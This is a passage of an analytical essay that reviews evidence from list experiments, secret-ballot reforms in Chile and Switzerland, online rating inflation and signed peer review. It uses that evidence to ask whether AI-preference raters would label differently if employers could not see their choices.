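A list protects people by mixing their sensitive answer with answers nobody cares about, and this makes the result much noisier. Blair and colleagues give the variance of each method for $N$ people, with equal numbers in the two groups of the list experiment:

$$V_{\text{direct}} = \frac{\pi^*(1-\pi^*) + \delta(1-\delta) - 2(\delta - \pi^*\delta)}{N-1}$$

$$V_{\text{list}} = \frac{\pi^*(1-\pi^*) + 4V(Y_0) + 4\,\text{cov}(Y_0, D^*)}{N-1}$$

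$Y_0$ is the number of harmless statements that are true of a person, and $D^*$ is 1 if the sensitive statement is true and 0 if not. In past experiments, $Y_0$ had an average variance of 0.75 and a covariance with $D^*$ of about 0.025. With those values, 2,000 people, a true share of 50 per cent and a bias of ten percentage points, the numerator is 0.24 for the direct question and 3.35 for the list. Variation in the harmless answers accounts for 3.00 of the 3.35.

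The standard error is 1.10 points for the direct question and 4.09 for the list. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so the list needs about 14 times as many people, or 28,000, to be as precise as a direct question asked of 2,000.

A biased estimate can therefore be closer to the truth than an unbiased one. With 1,000 people, a direct question has a smaller typical error than the unbiased method unless its bias is above about 5.5 points. Even that sample gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias only if it is more than 16 points. By these standards, 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate, and only 59 were large enough both to estimate the true share and to detect bias reliably.

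Judith Droitcour Miller, who introduced the method in 1984, suggested giving everyone two different harmless lists and adding the sensitive statement to only one of them, which roughly halves the variance. Even so, studies found almost no bias in reports of prejudice partly because they could not detect smaller biases. Blair and colleagues cautiously conclude only that average biases of 10 or 15 points are unlikely in most cases.

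### Can the lists be trusted?

The arithmetic works only if people count the sensitive statement truthfully when it is on their list ("no liars") and its presence doesn't change how they count the other statements ("no design effects"). Blair and colleagues had enough information to test for design effects in 166 experiments, and 160 passed.

Careless answers can break the first assumption even when nobody means to deceive. Suppose a tenth of respondents pick a number at random. On a list of four statements their answers run from 0 to 4 and average 2, while on a list of five they average 2.5. These people alone would raise the treatment group's average 0.05 above the control group's, so a sensitive statement that was true of nobody would seem true of 5 per cent. Random answers to a yes-or-no question cause a similar error, but a list takes more effort to answer, so more people may click through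 it without reading.

The choice of list can also change the estimate a lot. Blair, Coppock and Moor's *Supplementary Materials* includes several estimates of support for Vladimir Putin from March 2015. Between 88 and 92 per cent of Russians expressed support when asked directly. One list gave an estimate of 46 per cent, another 64 per cent, and two others about 79 per cent. These estimates imply that Russians overstated their support by between 9 and 43 points. Some of this variation is sampling error, and the wording differed, but a reader who saw only one of these studies could badly misjudge how afraid Russians were.

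People may also misreport in opposite directions. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, give the example of claims that fraud decided the 2020 US election, which a Democrat might be ashamed to believe and a Republican might be ashamed not to believe. If each party is half of the sample, and Democrats understate their belief by ten points while Republicans overstate theirs by ten, the total shows no bias. In their simulations, estimates of bias shrank towards zero in such cases, and a standard diagnostic test wrongly suggested that the experiment had failed. They used no survey data, so their work doesn't show how often this happens.

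An average near zero for prejudice could hide opposite errors that cancel out. In a 1994 American survey that Blair and colleagues include, people seemed to understate their opposition to policies such as affirmative action by about ten points. They seemed to overstate their discomfort with interracial dating, or with a black family moving in next door, by a similar amount.

Some respondents may not trust the list to protect their reputation. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, asked 1,965 Spaniards how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards, and included "immigrants" on the list for half of them. Among left-leaning respondents, adding immigrants lowered the average number of groups, so the estimated share who disliked immigrants was minus 11 per cent. When asked directly, 5 per cent said they disliked immigrants.

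Rinken and colleagues suspect these respondents worried that any high number might look like a confession, so they lowered their whole count to distance themselves clearly from prejudice. The result passes only a weak test of statistical significance. But their explanation would help explain a pattern they report from a second meta-analysis, from 2021, in which lists improved estimates by 8.5 points on average but did poorly on highly sensitive topics. If they are right, hiding an answer can backfire with people who want others to see it.

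Comparing a list experiment with a direct question shows only that the answers differ, so researchers need an independent source to find out which is right. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) chose a vote with a public result, Mississippi's 2011 "Personhood" initiative on abortion. According to the *Supplementary Materials*, 30.5 per cent of respondents admitted to the sensitive vote when asked directly, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 56.2 per cent. The materials don't include the official count, so the 26-point gap shows that the method made a great difference, but not which figure was closer to the truth.

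Bursztyn and colleagues looked at studies that could check individual answers, and found that list experiments and randomised response, which uses chance to disguise each answer, sometimes fail to make estimates more accurate. Complicated instructions can confuse people, and elaborate protection can make the question seem more dangerous.

Published studies may also be unrepresentative. Many researchers told Blair and colleagues that they had run a list experiment, found nothing and never written it up. Experiments that violated the method's assumptions probably went unpublished too. It's hard to say whether this raises or lowers the averages, since some researchers hoped to find bias and others hoped to rule it out.

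### Hidden AI use

Asking people about somebody else is a simpler way to protect them. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, wanted to know whether embarrassment could explain why surveys of AI use disagree by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. They asked 338 university students how much they used AI and how much their peers did. Students reported much more use by their peers than by themselves. KQED puts the gap at 30 points.

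Kale told reporters that students don't want their peers to see them as dishonest or unable to do the work. Shame is a plausible cause, but KQED notes that students may also overestimate how much everyone else uses AI. The 30-point difference is therefore a poor measure of how much students hide, even if many do hide something. A list experiment avoids this problem because both its estimates concern people's own behaviour.

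Whether people overstate or understate their AI use probably depends on who is asking, because a teacher and a manager may want opposite answers about the same behaviour. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that employees might overstate their use, since most employers now want staff to use AI. Imas agreed that the context matters.

### From respondents to raters

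The averages suggest that fear of a powerful person might distort answers more than embarrassment does. This matters for raters because they are more like employees than like students filling in a survey. Support for authoritarian regimes, which can jail their critics, had the largest bias, at 14 points. Claiming to have voted had a bias of 7 points, and non-voters usually risk no more than a little shame. Reports of prejudice, which can also be embarrassing, hardly changed.

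Survey methods differed between these topics, which weakens the comparison. Interviewers asked the questions in person in 27 of the 34 experiments on authoritarian regimes and in all 19 on vote buying. None of the experiments on racial or religious prejudice took place in person, and most were online. The larger gaps may therefore come partly from having an interviewer in the room. Blair and colleagues say that topic and survey method overlap too much in their data to separate their effects. The Kenyan voters are also a counterexample, since embarrassment explains their 16-point gap better than fear does.

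A few experiments in the *Supplementary Materials* are about work. In a survey of 160 people in the auctioneering business, 14 per cent admitted directly to using a "phantom bid", while the list estimate was 40 per cent. The figures for misrepresenting their experience were 19 and 53 per cent. Other workers seemed to exaggerate their enthusiasm. In one sample, 53 per cent said when asked directly that they liked their job better than the average worker does, while the list estimate was 29 per cent.

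But in another survey, 51 per cent of respondents admitted directly to doing slow, sloppy work on purpose, while two versions of the list gave estimates of only 10 and 35 per cent. These samples are small, and no experiment varied whether an employer could see the answers, but the results suggest that people sometimes alter what they say about their work and sometimes admit to more than expected.

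People's answers depend on whom they think they are answering. The Afrobarometer, a survey across African countries, ends by asking respondents who they believe sent the interviewer. Some say the government and others say a university, a company or a political party, and the answers vary widely between countries. Raters who work through a vendor may be just as unsure whether the vendor, the AI company or nobody will see their labels.

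Raters usually have little reason to be embarrassed about which chatbot answer they prefer, so embarrassment probably distorts most labels less than it distorts survey answers about drugs or voting. Any large effect is more likely to come from the employer's power over raters' pay and work. The survey evidence gives the most reason to expect a large effect when the employer has made its preferred answer clear, as xAI did on some political questions, and raters believe they could lose their jobs for choosing another.

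## Does a secret ballot change how people vote?

None of the survey experiments about work varied whether an employer could see the answers. Some electoral reforms made a change close to that by hiding people's votes. British voters chose their candidates in public until the Ballot Act of 18 July 1872 introduced paper ballots, according to History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot*. Votes have real consequences, unlike most survey answers. And because a secrecy law takes effect for everyone on a known date, researchers can compare how people voted before and after it.

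But a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Aidt and Jensen, in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, argue that rising incomes, growing cities and better education made buying votes uneconomical and so led countries to adopt the secret ballot. If so, voters may already have been escaping their landlords' control when the law changed. Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq (2016), in *An Introduction to Special Issue*, also question whether secrecy or economic modernisation ended electoral fraud. A more convincing study would compare places where many voters depended on a powerful person with places where few did, in the same country and at the same elections.

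### How Chilean landowners checked votes

*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) makes this comparison for Chile. Many large farms there relied on inquilinos, permanent workers who lived on the landowner's estate. Before 1958 each party issued its own ballot papers, so anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper. Only literate people could register to vote, so large landowners usually taught their workers to sign their names and registered them. On election day the owner went to vote with all his employees. Owners also kept political rivals away from the estates by questioning anyone who visited a worker's home.

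Inquilinos who displeased the estate owner could lose both their job and their home. Most families probably thought life on the estate was better than migratory labour or work in the nitrate fields of the northern desert.

All four of Blair and colleagues' conditions for a distorted answer seem to have held on these estates. The worker cared how the landowner reacted, and the landowner could learn the vote, was known to favour the right-wing parties, and could evict people. The law of 31 May 1958 directly removed only the second condition. It replaced the parties' papers with a single official ballot that listed every party, so the landowner could no longer easily find out how an inquilino had voted. He still had his political opinions and his power to evict.

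### What happened after 1958

Baland and Robinson matched election results with farm censuses for 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. They divided the municipalities into two halves by the number of inquilinos relative to registered voters. The table, from the working-paper version (Baland and Robinson 2006), gives the right-wing parties' vote share in the 1957 and 1965 parliamentary elections.

| Municipalities | 1957 | 1965 | Change in points |
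|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inquilinos | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 |
| More inquilinos | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 |
| Gap between them | 17.0 points | 2.9 points | −14.1 |

The right lost support across the country, for reasons that may have had little to do with secrecy. But it lost 14.1 points more where there were more inquilinos, which Baland and Robinson attribute to the landowners' loss of control. In Colchagua province, where landowners were especially powerful, the right-wing share fell from 70.2 per cent to 22.5 per cent.

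Splitting the municipalities into halves ignores differences within each half, so Baland and Robinson also estimated an equation. A simplified version is:

$$\text{Right}_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta\,q_{it} + \Delta\beta\,(q_{it} \times T_t) + \text{other terms}$$

$\text{Right}_{it}$ is the right-wing vote share in municipality $i$ at election $t$, and $\alpha_i$ captures whatever stayed the same about that municipality. $q_{it}$ is the number of inquilinos divided by the number of voters, and $T_t$ is 1 in 1965 and 0 in 1957. If landowners controlled votes until the reform, $\beta$ should be positive, $\Delta\beta$ should be negative, and their sum should be about zero.

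The estimates in the main version were 0.438 and −0.435. In 1957, a municipality where $q$ was one standard deviation (0.14) higher therefore gave the right about 6.1 percentage points more of the vote, a difference that had disappeared by 1965.

The six-point change is measured across all voters, most of whom weren't inquilinos. Under Baland and Robinson's assumptions, $\beta$ is the extra tendency of inquilinos to vote for the right, multiplied by the share of inquilinos who were registered voters. If all of them were registered, they were 44 percentage points more likely to vote for the right than people outside farming. If only half were, the figure is 88 points. As with tax evasion in surveys, the change in the total can be modest even when the effect on the people who had something to fear is very large.

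### How strong is the Chilean evidence?

The timing helps to rule out gradual modernisation as the explanation. Baland and Robinson found that the link between inquilinos and right-wing voting was about equally strong in 1949, 1953 and 1957. It weakened in 1961, the first parliamentary election after the reform, and weakened further by 1965. If voters had slowly become more independent, the link would probably have started to weaken before the 1958 reform.

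The size of the effect is less certain. The official records don't show how many inquilinos voted, so Baland and Robinson had to make assumptions about registration, which grew a lot between 1957 and 1965. When they let each province follow its own trend and added other controls, the working paper's estimates shrank to 0.259 and −0.294. They found no clear change after the reform when they assumed that the number of inquilino voters had stayed constant, but they consider that assumption one of the least plausible.

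Some inquilinos may also have changed their minds. The Christian Democrats, a party founded in 1957, became more progressive in the 1960s and appealed strongly to rural voters. Secrecy may have helped the party reach them, because parties have little reason to campaign among people whose landlord decides their votes. The 14.1 points could therefore reflect inquilinos who were persuaded by the new campaigns as well as those who voted as they had always wanted.

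A follow-up study quoted in Bellemare's *Land and Politics* found that land prices fell by about 26 per cent after the reform in areas where landowners had relied most on inquilinos. This makes sense if buyers had been paying partly for control of the workers' votes. However, landowners may also have expected worse treatment from governments that no longer depended on them, which would lower prices too.

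### Why good jobs make votes cheap

Baland and Robinson also explain why employers, rather than parties, usually controlled the votes. A landowner can't see how hard each worker tries, only how good the harvest is. To encourage effort, he offers a job that is better than the alternatives and fires workers whose output is poor. Because workers don't want to lose these jobs, the landowner can also use the threat of firing to demand their votes.

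Let $r$ be the amount by which the job beats the worker's best alternative in each period. Let $p$ be the chance that a hard-working employee keeps the job until the next period, and $d$ the weight the worker gives to the next period compared with this one. The total value of having this job rather than the alternative is then:

$$R = r + dp\,r + (dp)^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-dp}$$

Let $b$ be the value the worker places on voting for their own party. Controlling the vote is profitable for the landowner when $R > b$ and a party values the vote enough. The landowner doesn't have to compensate the worker fully for giving up the vote, because the worker would rather comply than lose the job.

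Suppose a job pays $100 a week more than the alternative, and the worker values future money as much as present money. If the worker has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the job each week, $R$ is $2,000. If the chance is only 50 per cent, $R$ is $200. Job insecurity can therefore weaken an employer's hold, since a worker who expects to be out of work soon anyway gains less by obeying. But workers with very poor alternatives have a larger $r$, which strengthens the employer's hold.

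Raters lose much less by choosing a response they don't prefer than they would by voting against their party. A single label therefore matters less to the rater as well as to the employer, and even a weak threat could change it.

### Four Swiss votes on the same question

Switzerland provides a second, less precise historical test. Between 1866 and 1877, Swiss voters rejected four very similar proposals to stop cantons, the country's regional units, from denying the vote to men who had moved from another canton. Switzerland introduced the secret ballot in 1872, between the second and third votes.

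In *Landholding Inequality, Social Control, and Mass Opposition to Suffrage Extension*, Emmenegger, Thoma and Walter (2023) found less support for the proposals in districts where a few people owned much of the land. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). Support was 3.6 points lower where the index was 0.1 higher. When they used soil, climate and terrain to isolate the effect of inequality, the estimates rose to 6.2 and 8.4 points. Most voters in these districts owned little land, so Emmenegger and colleagues argue that local elites had influenced them.

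*The Secret Ballot, Landholding Inequality, and Popular Support for Suffrage Extension*, a conference paper by Emmenegger and Thoma on the same four votes, reports that the secret ballot significantly reduced the effect of unequal landholding. The national totals do not show this. The share voting no was 56.9 and 51.9 per cent in the two open votes of 1866, then 50.6 per cent in 1875 and 61.8 per cent in 1877. Opposition was highest in a secret vote, presumably for other reasons, even though secrecy had weakened landowners' influence.

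The study covers only four votes, and its data on landholding come from a census taken about thirty years later. Still, the result agrees with the Chilean one, which comes from a different country and century. Emmenegger and colleagues add that elites also influenced people through schools and churches, and that people came to accept the local hierarchy as natural. A secret ballot protects voters who privately disagree with their landlord, but it can do little to counter this kind of influence.

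### Secret in law, secret in the voter's mind

A ballot that is secret by law can still reveal the voter's choice. Baland and Robinson describe French elections before 1913 in which the thickness, colour or size of the paper let officials work out how someone had voted. The officials then told local notables, who were often the voter's landlord or employer.

Totals can also reveal individual choices if few people contribute to them. Caselli and Falco (2022), in *Your vote is (no) secret!*, studied Italy, where candidates learn how many votes they received at each polling station. If a station has few voters, a candidate can more easily guess how particular people voted. In data on politicians in all Italian municipalities from 1989 to 2015, incumbents were more likely to win re-election where there were fewer voters per station. Fear of the incumbent is a plausible reason, but election results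 can't show what voters were thinking. Totals from a team of three raters would present a similar risk, even without names.

Conversely, voters may feel exposed even when their ballots are secret. In a nationally representative survey, *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (2012) found that 25 per cent of respondents did not believe their choices were kept secret. Dowling, Doherty and colleagues (2019), in *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy*, found similar doubts in the United States, with many people saying that someone could match their ballot to their name or that others could see their choices while they voted.

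These beliefs may influence votes. *Is There a Secret Ballot?* found that social forces appeared to influence people's votes more if they doubted that the ballot was secret. But the study didn't assign people to doubt it, so the doubters may have differed in other ways, such as having more politically involved families. More than 70 per cent of respondents also said they told others how they voted, and a voter who expects a spouse to ask may feel pressure even if the ballot itself is secret.

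In an experiment before the 2010 US general election, Gerber, Huber and colleagues sent registered voters letters about the protections that keep ballots secret (*Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?*). The letters raised turnout among people with no record of having voted, but didn't appear to affect people who had voted before. The law was the same for everyone, so information about secrecy was enough to change behaviour. The experiment measured only turnout, so it doesn't show whether the letters changed anyone's choice of candidate.

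### Telling the neighbours

Another experiment made voting less private. In the United States, official records show who voted but not whom they voted for. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure And Voter Turnout*, drew on these records when they sent mailings to 80,000 households before Michigan's August 2006 primary. The mildest version reminded people that voting is a civic duty. Stronger versions promised to tell the rest of the household, or the neighbours, whether the recipient had voted.

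Turnout was substantially higher among people who received these promises. Because the experiment randomised the mailings, it is clear evidence that the prospect of being seen can change behaviour outside a laboratory, even when the observers are neighbours with no control over anyone's income. People also disliked the mailings, and many households that received their neighbours' voting records phoned to ask for removal from future mailing lists, according to J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*.

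Turnout rose both when the Michigan mailings led people to expect that others would learn whether they had voted and when the 2010 letters told people that their ballots were private. These results are compatible because people can want credit for voting, which most people approve of, and still want to keep their choice of candidate private.

Turning out to vote is more like a rater doing the work than choosing an answer. The Michigan result suggests that raters might put in more effort if colleagues could see whether they had finished their tasks. It gives little reason to think they would choose a different chatbot response, because the neighbours never learned how anyone voted and the mailings didn't favour a candidate.

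### Union cards and the employer's campaign

Union recognition seems to offer a more direct test of pressure at work. In some Canadian provinces a union can prove its support by collecting signed cards from workers, while in others the workers must also vote in secret. If unions win less often where a vote is required, that might suggest workers sign cards only to please the organiser in front of them.

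But a vote also takes place later than the signing of cards, which gives the employer time to campaign. Managers can try to persuade workers that a union would be bad for them, or frighten them with talk of closures. A lower success rate could therefore mean that secrecy reduced pressure from the organiser, or that the employer's campaign worked. Comparing quick votes with slow ones would help to separate these explanations, because both are secret but slow votes give the employer much more time.

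The same problem could arise if an AI company made its labels anonymous while also issuing new guidelines or retraining its raters. A change in the labels might then have nothing to do with anonymity.

Baland and Robinson note that even with a secret ballot, an employer can punish visible political activity, such as joining a union or a demonstration. Similarly, hiding raters' labels would not hide what they write in a company chat channel or in the rationales that some projects require.

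### From tenants to raters

The Chilean reform is the best evidence in this section that people report different choices when someone who controls their livelihood can no longer see those choices. Some raters are in a similar position, but the 14.1-point shift is a poor forecast of how much their labels would change. Raters who lose access to a platform don't normally lose their homes as well, and many can look for work elsewhere. Inquilinos also knew which parties the landowner supported, whereas raters often have to guess what a reviewer wants.

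One label is also unlikely to cost anyone a job. A reviewer who sees that a rater preferred a blunter answer about the 2020 election may disagree and move on. Pressure is more likely to build up over many labels, because a reviewer may check a rater's work every week, whereas a landowner checked a vote every few years. A rater who has had several labels rejected can learn what the reviewer likes, and may by then follow it out of habit rather than fear.

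If depending on an employer for their livelihood affects raters as it affected inquilinos, anonymity should change labels more for raters who live on this work than for raters who do it for extra money. The difference should appear mainly on questions where raters know which answer the employer prefers.

Unlike labels, votes also don't need to be checked for mistakes. The philosopher John Stuart Mill nevertheless opposed the secret ballot, because he thought voters held their votes in trust for others and should answer for them in public. Most democracies rejected this argument, but it is harder to dismiss for raters, because their employers pay them to read both responses carefully and have good reason to find out whether they did.

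## Do raters in other fields score differently when they are named?

Surveys and elections ask people for an opinion or a choice, while AI raters judge the quality of a piece of work. Employers who score freelancers, customers who review sellers and academics who review each other's papers do this too, so they are probably the closest comparison to AI raters outside the labelling industry. Researchers have studied how their scores change when the recipient or the public can see them.

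### Public and private scores for freelancers

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) examines a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer gives the worker a public score from 1 to 5 stars and can add a written comment. The paper's 2020 draft, which contains the detailed figures, reports that the share of contracts with a perfect score grew from 33 to 85 per cent in six years.

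The platform thought employers might be more candid in private. According to an earlier draft by Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in April 2013 it began asking them a second question: "Would you hire this freelancer again, if you had a similar project?" It told employers that it would use their answers only internally and would not show them to the worker or to other employers. For each private answer, the table shows how often the employers who gave it also gave a near-perfect public score.

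| Private answer | Share of employers | Of these, gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

About 15 per cent of employers gave one of the two negative answers in private, while fewer than 4 per cent gave a public score of three stars or less in the same period. Of the employers who said in private that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 per cent still gave at least four stars in public. Employers almost never gave a positive answer in private and a low score in public.

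Part of this gap may exist because the two questions asked about different things. An employer might give four stars to someone who worked hard but was too slow to hire again. A better comparison became possible in June 2014, when the platform replaced the private question with a score from 0 to 10 for how likely the employer was to recommend the worker. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly. The difference in wording can't easily explain these opposite trends.

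In March 2015 the platform announced that it would publish the private scores. It put each worker's average score on their profile and updated it only after five new scores, so workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. The private scores started to rise immediately.

Employers might have become happier because the new information helped them find better workers. To test this, Filippas and colleagues trained a program on comments from before the change to predict the private score from the text, then compared its predictions with the scores employers gave. After disclosure, actual scores rose by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale relative to the predictions, or about 8 per cent of a standard deviation in the gap between actual and predicted scores. When the analysis allowed for a trend, the extra rise was 0.067 points at first and grew by 0.011 points a month,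 which comes to about 0.2 points after a year.

These changes are small, but the average was already above 9 and had little room to rise. The platform also introduced disclosure for everyone at once, which left no control group, so the estimate depends on the comments keeping the same meaning afterward.

The disclosure made a bad score harmful to the worker but didn't name the employer, whose identity stayed mostly hidden. Filippas and colleagues infer that many employers inflated their scores out of guilt about damaging someone's prospects, but they also mention that workers may have begun telling employers how much the private scores now mattered. In a platform survey reported in their 2019 draft, 20 per cent of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

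The comments also helped to show how much of the long rise in public scores came from lower standards. The average rose from 3.96 stars at the start of 2006 to 4.86 at the start of 2016. When Filippas and colleagues trained their program on early comments and scores, it predicted an average of only 4.25 for the comments of 2016. The share of the rise that better work can't explain is therefore:

$$\frac{4.86 - 4.25}{4.86 - 3.96} \approx 68\%$$

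In the published version, Filippas and colleagues attribute "much of" the rise to inflation in the marketplace they studied most closely. The true share could exceed 68 per cent if employers' comments also became more flattering. A simpler comparison also suggests that standards fell. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008, but 2.4 stars in 2015.

### Who bears the cost of a bad score

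Filippas and colleagues explain the inflation with a model of an employer who has just paid for bad work and must decide whether to admit it in public. Telling the truth gives the employer some satisfaction, worth $b$. A bad score lowers the worker's future pay by $\Delta w$, and employer $i$ feels a fraction $c_i$ of that loss, perhaps through guilt, complaints, or other workers' reluctance to work for a strict rater. The employer lies if:

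$$b \le c_i\,\Delta w$$

The worker's loss depends on how honest other employers are. If a share $p$ of them report bad work truthfully, it is:

$$\Delta w(p) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_H - q_L)^2}{k - pk^2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of workers who are good, $q_H$ and $q_L$ are the chances that a good worker and a weak worker do a job well, and $k$ is the chance that a randomly chosen worker does it badly. Suppose half the workers are good, and good workers succeed 80 per cent of the time and weak ones 20 per cent. A bad score costs the worker 0.36 of the value of a successful job if every employer is honest, but 0.18 if they all lie about bad work. When everyone gets a good score, employers learn little about a worker from one, so losing it costs the worker less.

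In this simple version, the incentive to lie weakens as lying spreads, so the model explains why scores are too high better than why they kept rising for a decade. Filippas and colleagues argue that on a real scale with several levels, a low score looks worse as it becomes rarer, so employers become more reluctant to give one. This seems plausible. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, cite a report that an average of 4.6 stars puts an Uber driver at risk of losing access to the app.

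A chatbot doesn't lose wages when a rater prefers another response, so most raters have little reason to feel guilty about a harsh label. In this respect, rating a chatbot's answer is more like rating a product than rating a freelancer. Filippas and colleagues expect much less inflation in product ratings, and note that these have lower averages and a wider spread, and in some cases fall over time. But products differ from freelancers in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

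Reviewers who grade other raters are in a position more like the employer's. A bad grade from them may cost somebody their income, so they might be too generous. An ordinary rater may also worry about the consequences of a label, but because of how the reviewer would react to it, not out of sympathy with the chatbot.

Preference labels also leave less room for leniency. An employer can give every freelancer five stars, but a rater who compares two responses can't favour both. The US Army sets a similar limit by letting senior raters give "most qualified" to at most half of the officers they rate. A lenient rater could still call a tie or report a strong preference as a weak one. Raters who score each response separately can be generous to every response.

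The wording of a scale can also make a large difference to ratings. In the summer of 2018, Garg and Johari analysed a 90-day randomised trial on a large online labour market, which added a question to the form clients fill in after a job. Some clients saw numbers from 0 to 5, while others saw phrases. One set of phrases ran from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!", and another compared the freelancer with others the client had hired. On the numeric scale, 80.6 per cent of freelancers received the top score, compared with fewer than 35.8 per cent when clients saw phrases.

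Rating with phrases spread the scores out, but clients may not have been more candid, since even a very satisfied client might hesitate to call someone the best possible freelancer. Scores given with phrases also didn't rise during the trial, whereas scores on a new numeric system on the same platform had risen by about 0.3 points (on a five-star scale) over a similar period. The effect of a new scale or new guidelines could therefore be mistaken for an effect of anonymity.

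### When the other side can answer back

Freelancers on the site that Filippas and colleagues studied couldn't retaliate for a bad score by giving one, because the site hid both sides' feedback until both had submitted it or 14 days had passed. eBay's older system made retaliation easier. Buyers and sellers rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared as soon as its author submitted it.

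*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. The buyer and seller both left feedback in about 460,000 of them, and both ratings were positive in 98 per cent of those. Buyers left what the paper calls problematic feedback (negative, neutral or later withdrawn) in 8,163 cases. The seller's feedback was also problematic in 60 per cent of those cases.

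The order and timing of ratings are better evidence of retaliation than matching complaints, since a sale that goes wrong can annoy both people. When both ratings were problematic, the seller had rated second more than 85 per cent of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating took a median of 0.77 days to do so if the buyer had already given one, compared with 2.98 days if the buyer's rating had been positive.

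Bolton and colleagues also measured how closely the buyer's and seller's ratings agreed, using Kendall's tau, a correlation measure that runs from −1 to 1. Tau was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. If both were only describing the sale, the order shouldn't have mattered so much. Buyers who criticised a seller and still got a positive rating had usually waited until the seller had rated them.

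These data can't show how many unhappy buyers kept quiet or gave a positive rating out of fear. However, buyers could see on a seller's page how that seller had responded to past complaints, so they had a reason to be careful. In spring 2007, eBay began to collect additional ratings from buyers only, and according to Garg and Johari it showed these only as anonymous totals. It later stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Filippas and colleagues cite 2016 research by Klein and colleagues that found this later change made the ratings more informative and buyers more satisfied.

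In a large randomised experiment, Airbnb tested a different remedy by hiding some reviews until both guest and host had written one, while others appeared immediately. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found that hiding reviews reduced both retaliation and the exchange of favours, and that ratings fell slightly as a result. Filippas and colleagues cite a 1.2 per cent drop in the share of five-star ratings.

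The only thing the experiment changed was when people could read each other's reviews. Guests still expected the host to read theirs eventually, and many may have held back because they had met the host or stayed in the host's home. Hiding reviews temporarily also led more people to write them, partly because they were curious about what the other person had said. Some of the fall in ratings may therefore have come from new reviewers with worse experiences. Garg and Johari describe other work on Airbnb in which encouraging more people to leave reviews produced more negative ones.

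The rules for people who rate AI systems can resemble the old eBay system, with the reviewer in the seller's position. The reviewer sees the rater's label before deciding whether to approve the work. This can influence the rater even if the reviewer isn't vengeful, since an honest disagreement can also lead to a rejected label.

Public replies to reviews may affect how carefully people write them and what they say. After hotels begin answering their online reviews, they get fewer but longer negative ones, according to research by Proserpio and Zervas that Filippas and colleagues summarise. Proserpio and Zervas think that unhappy guests avoid leaving short complaints they couldn't defend if the hotel is likely to scrutinise them. This may remove some careless criticism, but it can also discourage guests who have a fair complaint and don't want to argue about it. The direction of the effect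 is still disputed, since Chevalier and colleagues, also cited by Filippas and colleagues, find that replies encourage negative reviews because guests think somebody is listening.

### Signed peer review

Academic journals ask expert reviewers to comment on a paper and recommend whether to publish it. Traditionally, the paper's authors don't learn who the reviewers are. Like AI raters, reviewers have to read carefully and apply criteria that leave room for judgement. Several medical journals have randomised whether reviewers were named, so peer review provides some of the most rigorous evidence available.

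*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen and colleagues, 1999) reports an early trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal. The trial randomly assigned reviewers either to have their names revealed to the manuscript's authors or to remain anonymous. Two editors and the manuscript's corresponding author, who did not know about the experiment, then rated each review with a standard questionnaire. Naming reviewers made no significant difference to the quality of their reviews, the time they took or whether they recommended publication. The journal began to reveal reviewers' names in 1999, after finding that this did no apparent harm.

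A trial by Walsh and colleagues at the British Journal of Psychiatry had a different result. The researchers asked 322 reviewers whether they would sign their reviews, and 245 agreed. They then randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to those reviewers for signed or unsigned review. The signed reviews were 5.5 per cent higher in quality, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. They were also more courteous and took longer to write, and reviewers who signed were more likely to recommend publication.

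Named reviewers therefore seem to have been both more careful and more lenient. The trial had no independent measure of which papers deserved publication, so we can't tell whether anonymous reviewers were too harsh or named ones too kind. The more favourable recommendations may reflect the same kindness as the greater courtesy, but reviewers who spend longer on a paper may also find more to like in it.

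The trial also left out the 24 per cent of reviewers who refused to sign. Signing may have changed their reviews the most, for example if they were junior researchers afraid of offending someone senior. An AI company that asked for volunteers to label under their own names would face the same problem, because raters with unpopular opinions might be the first to decline.

Other, weaker comparisons give some support to the finding that signed reviews are of higher quality. The *Retrospective analysis* found that review quality was about 5 per cent higher at BMC Infectious Diseases, where reviewers signed, than at BMC Microbiology, where they did not. As in the psychiatry trial, signed reviews scored higher on the two questions about the paper's methods and how constructive the review was. But the two journals cover different fields and presumably use different reviewers.

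*The academic impact of Open Science* (2025), a review of research on open science, describes a study by Thelwall of journals published by MDPI, where reviewers could choose whether to sign. Signed reviews were 15 per cent longer on average. Signing may not have caused the extra length, because reviewers may be more willing to sign reviews they worked hard on. The review also covers a second randomised trial at a medical journal, which found no difference in quality, and concludes that naming reviewers generally has neutral to positive effects.

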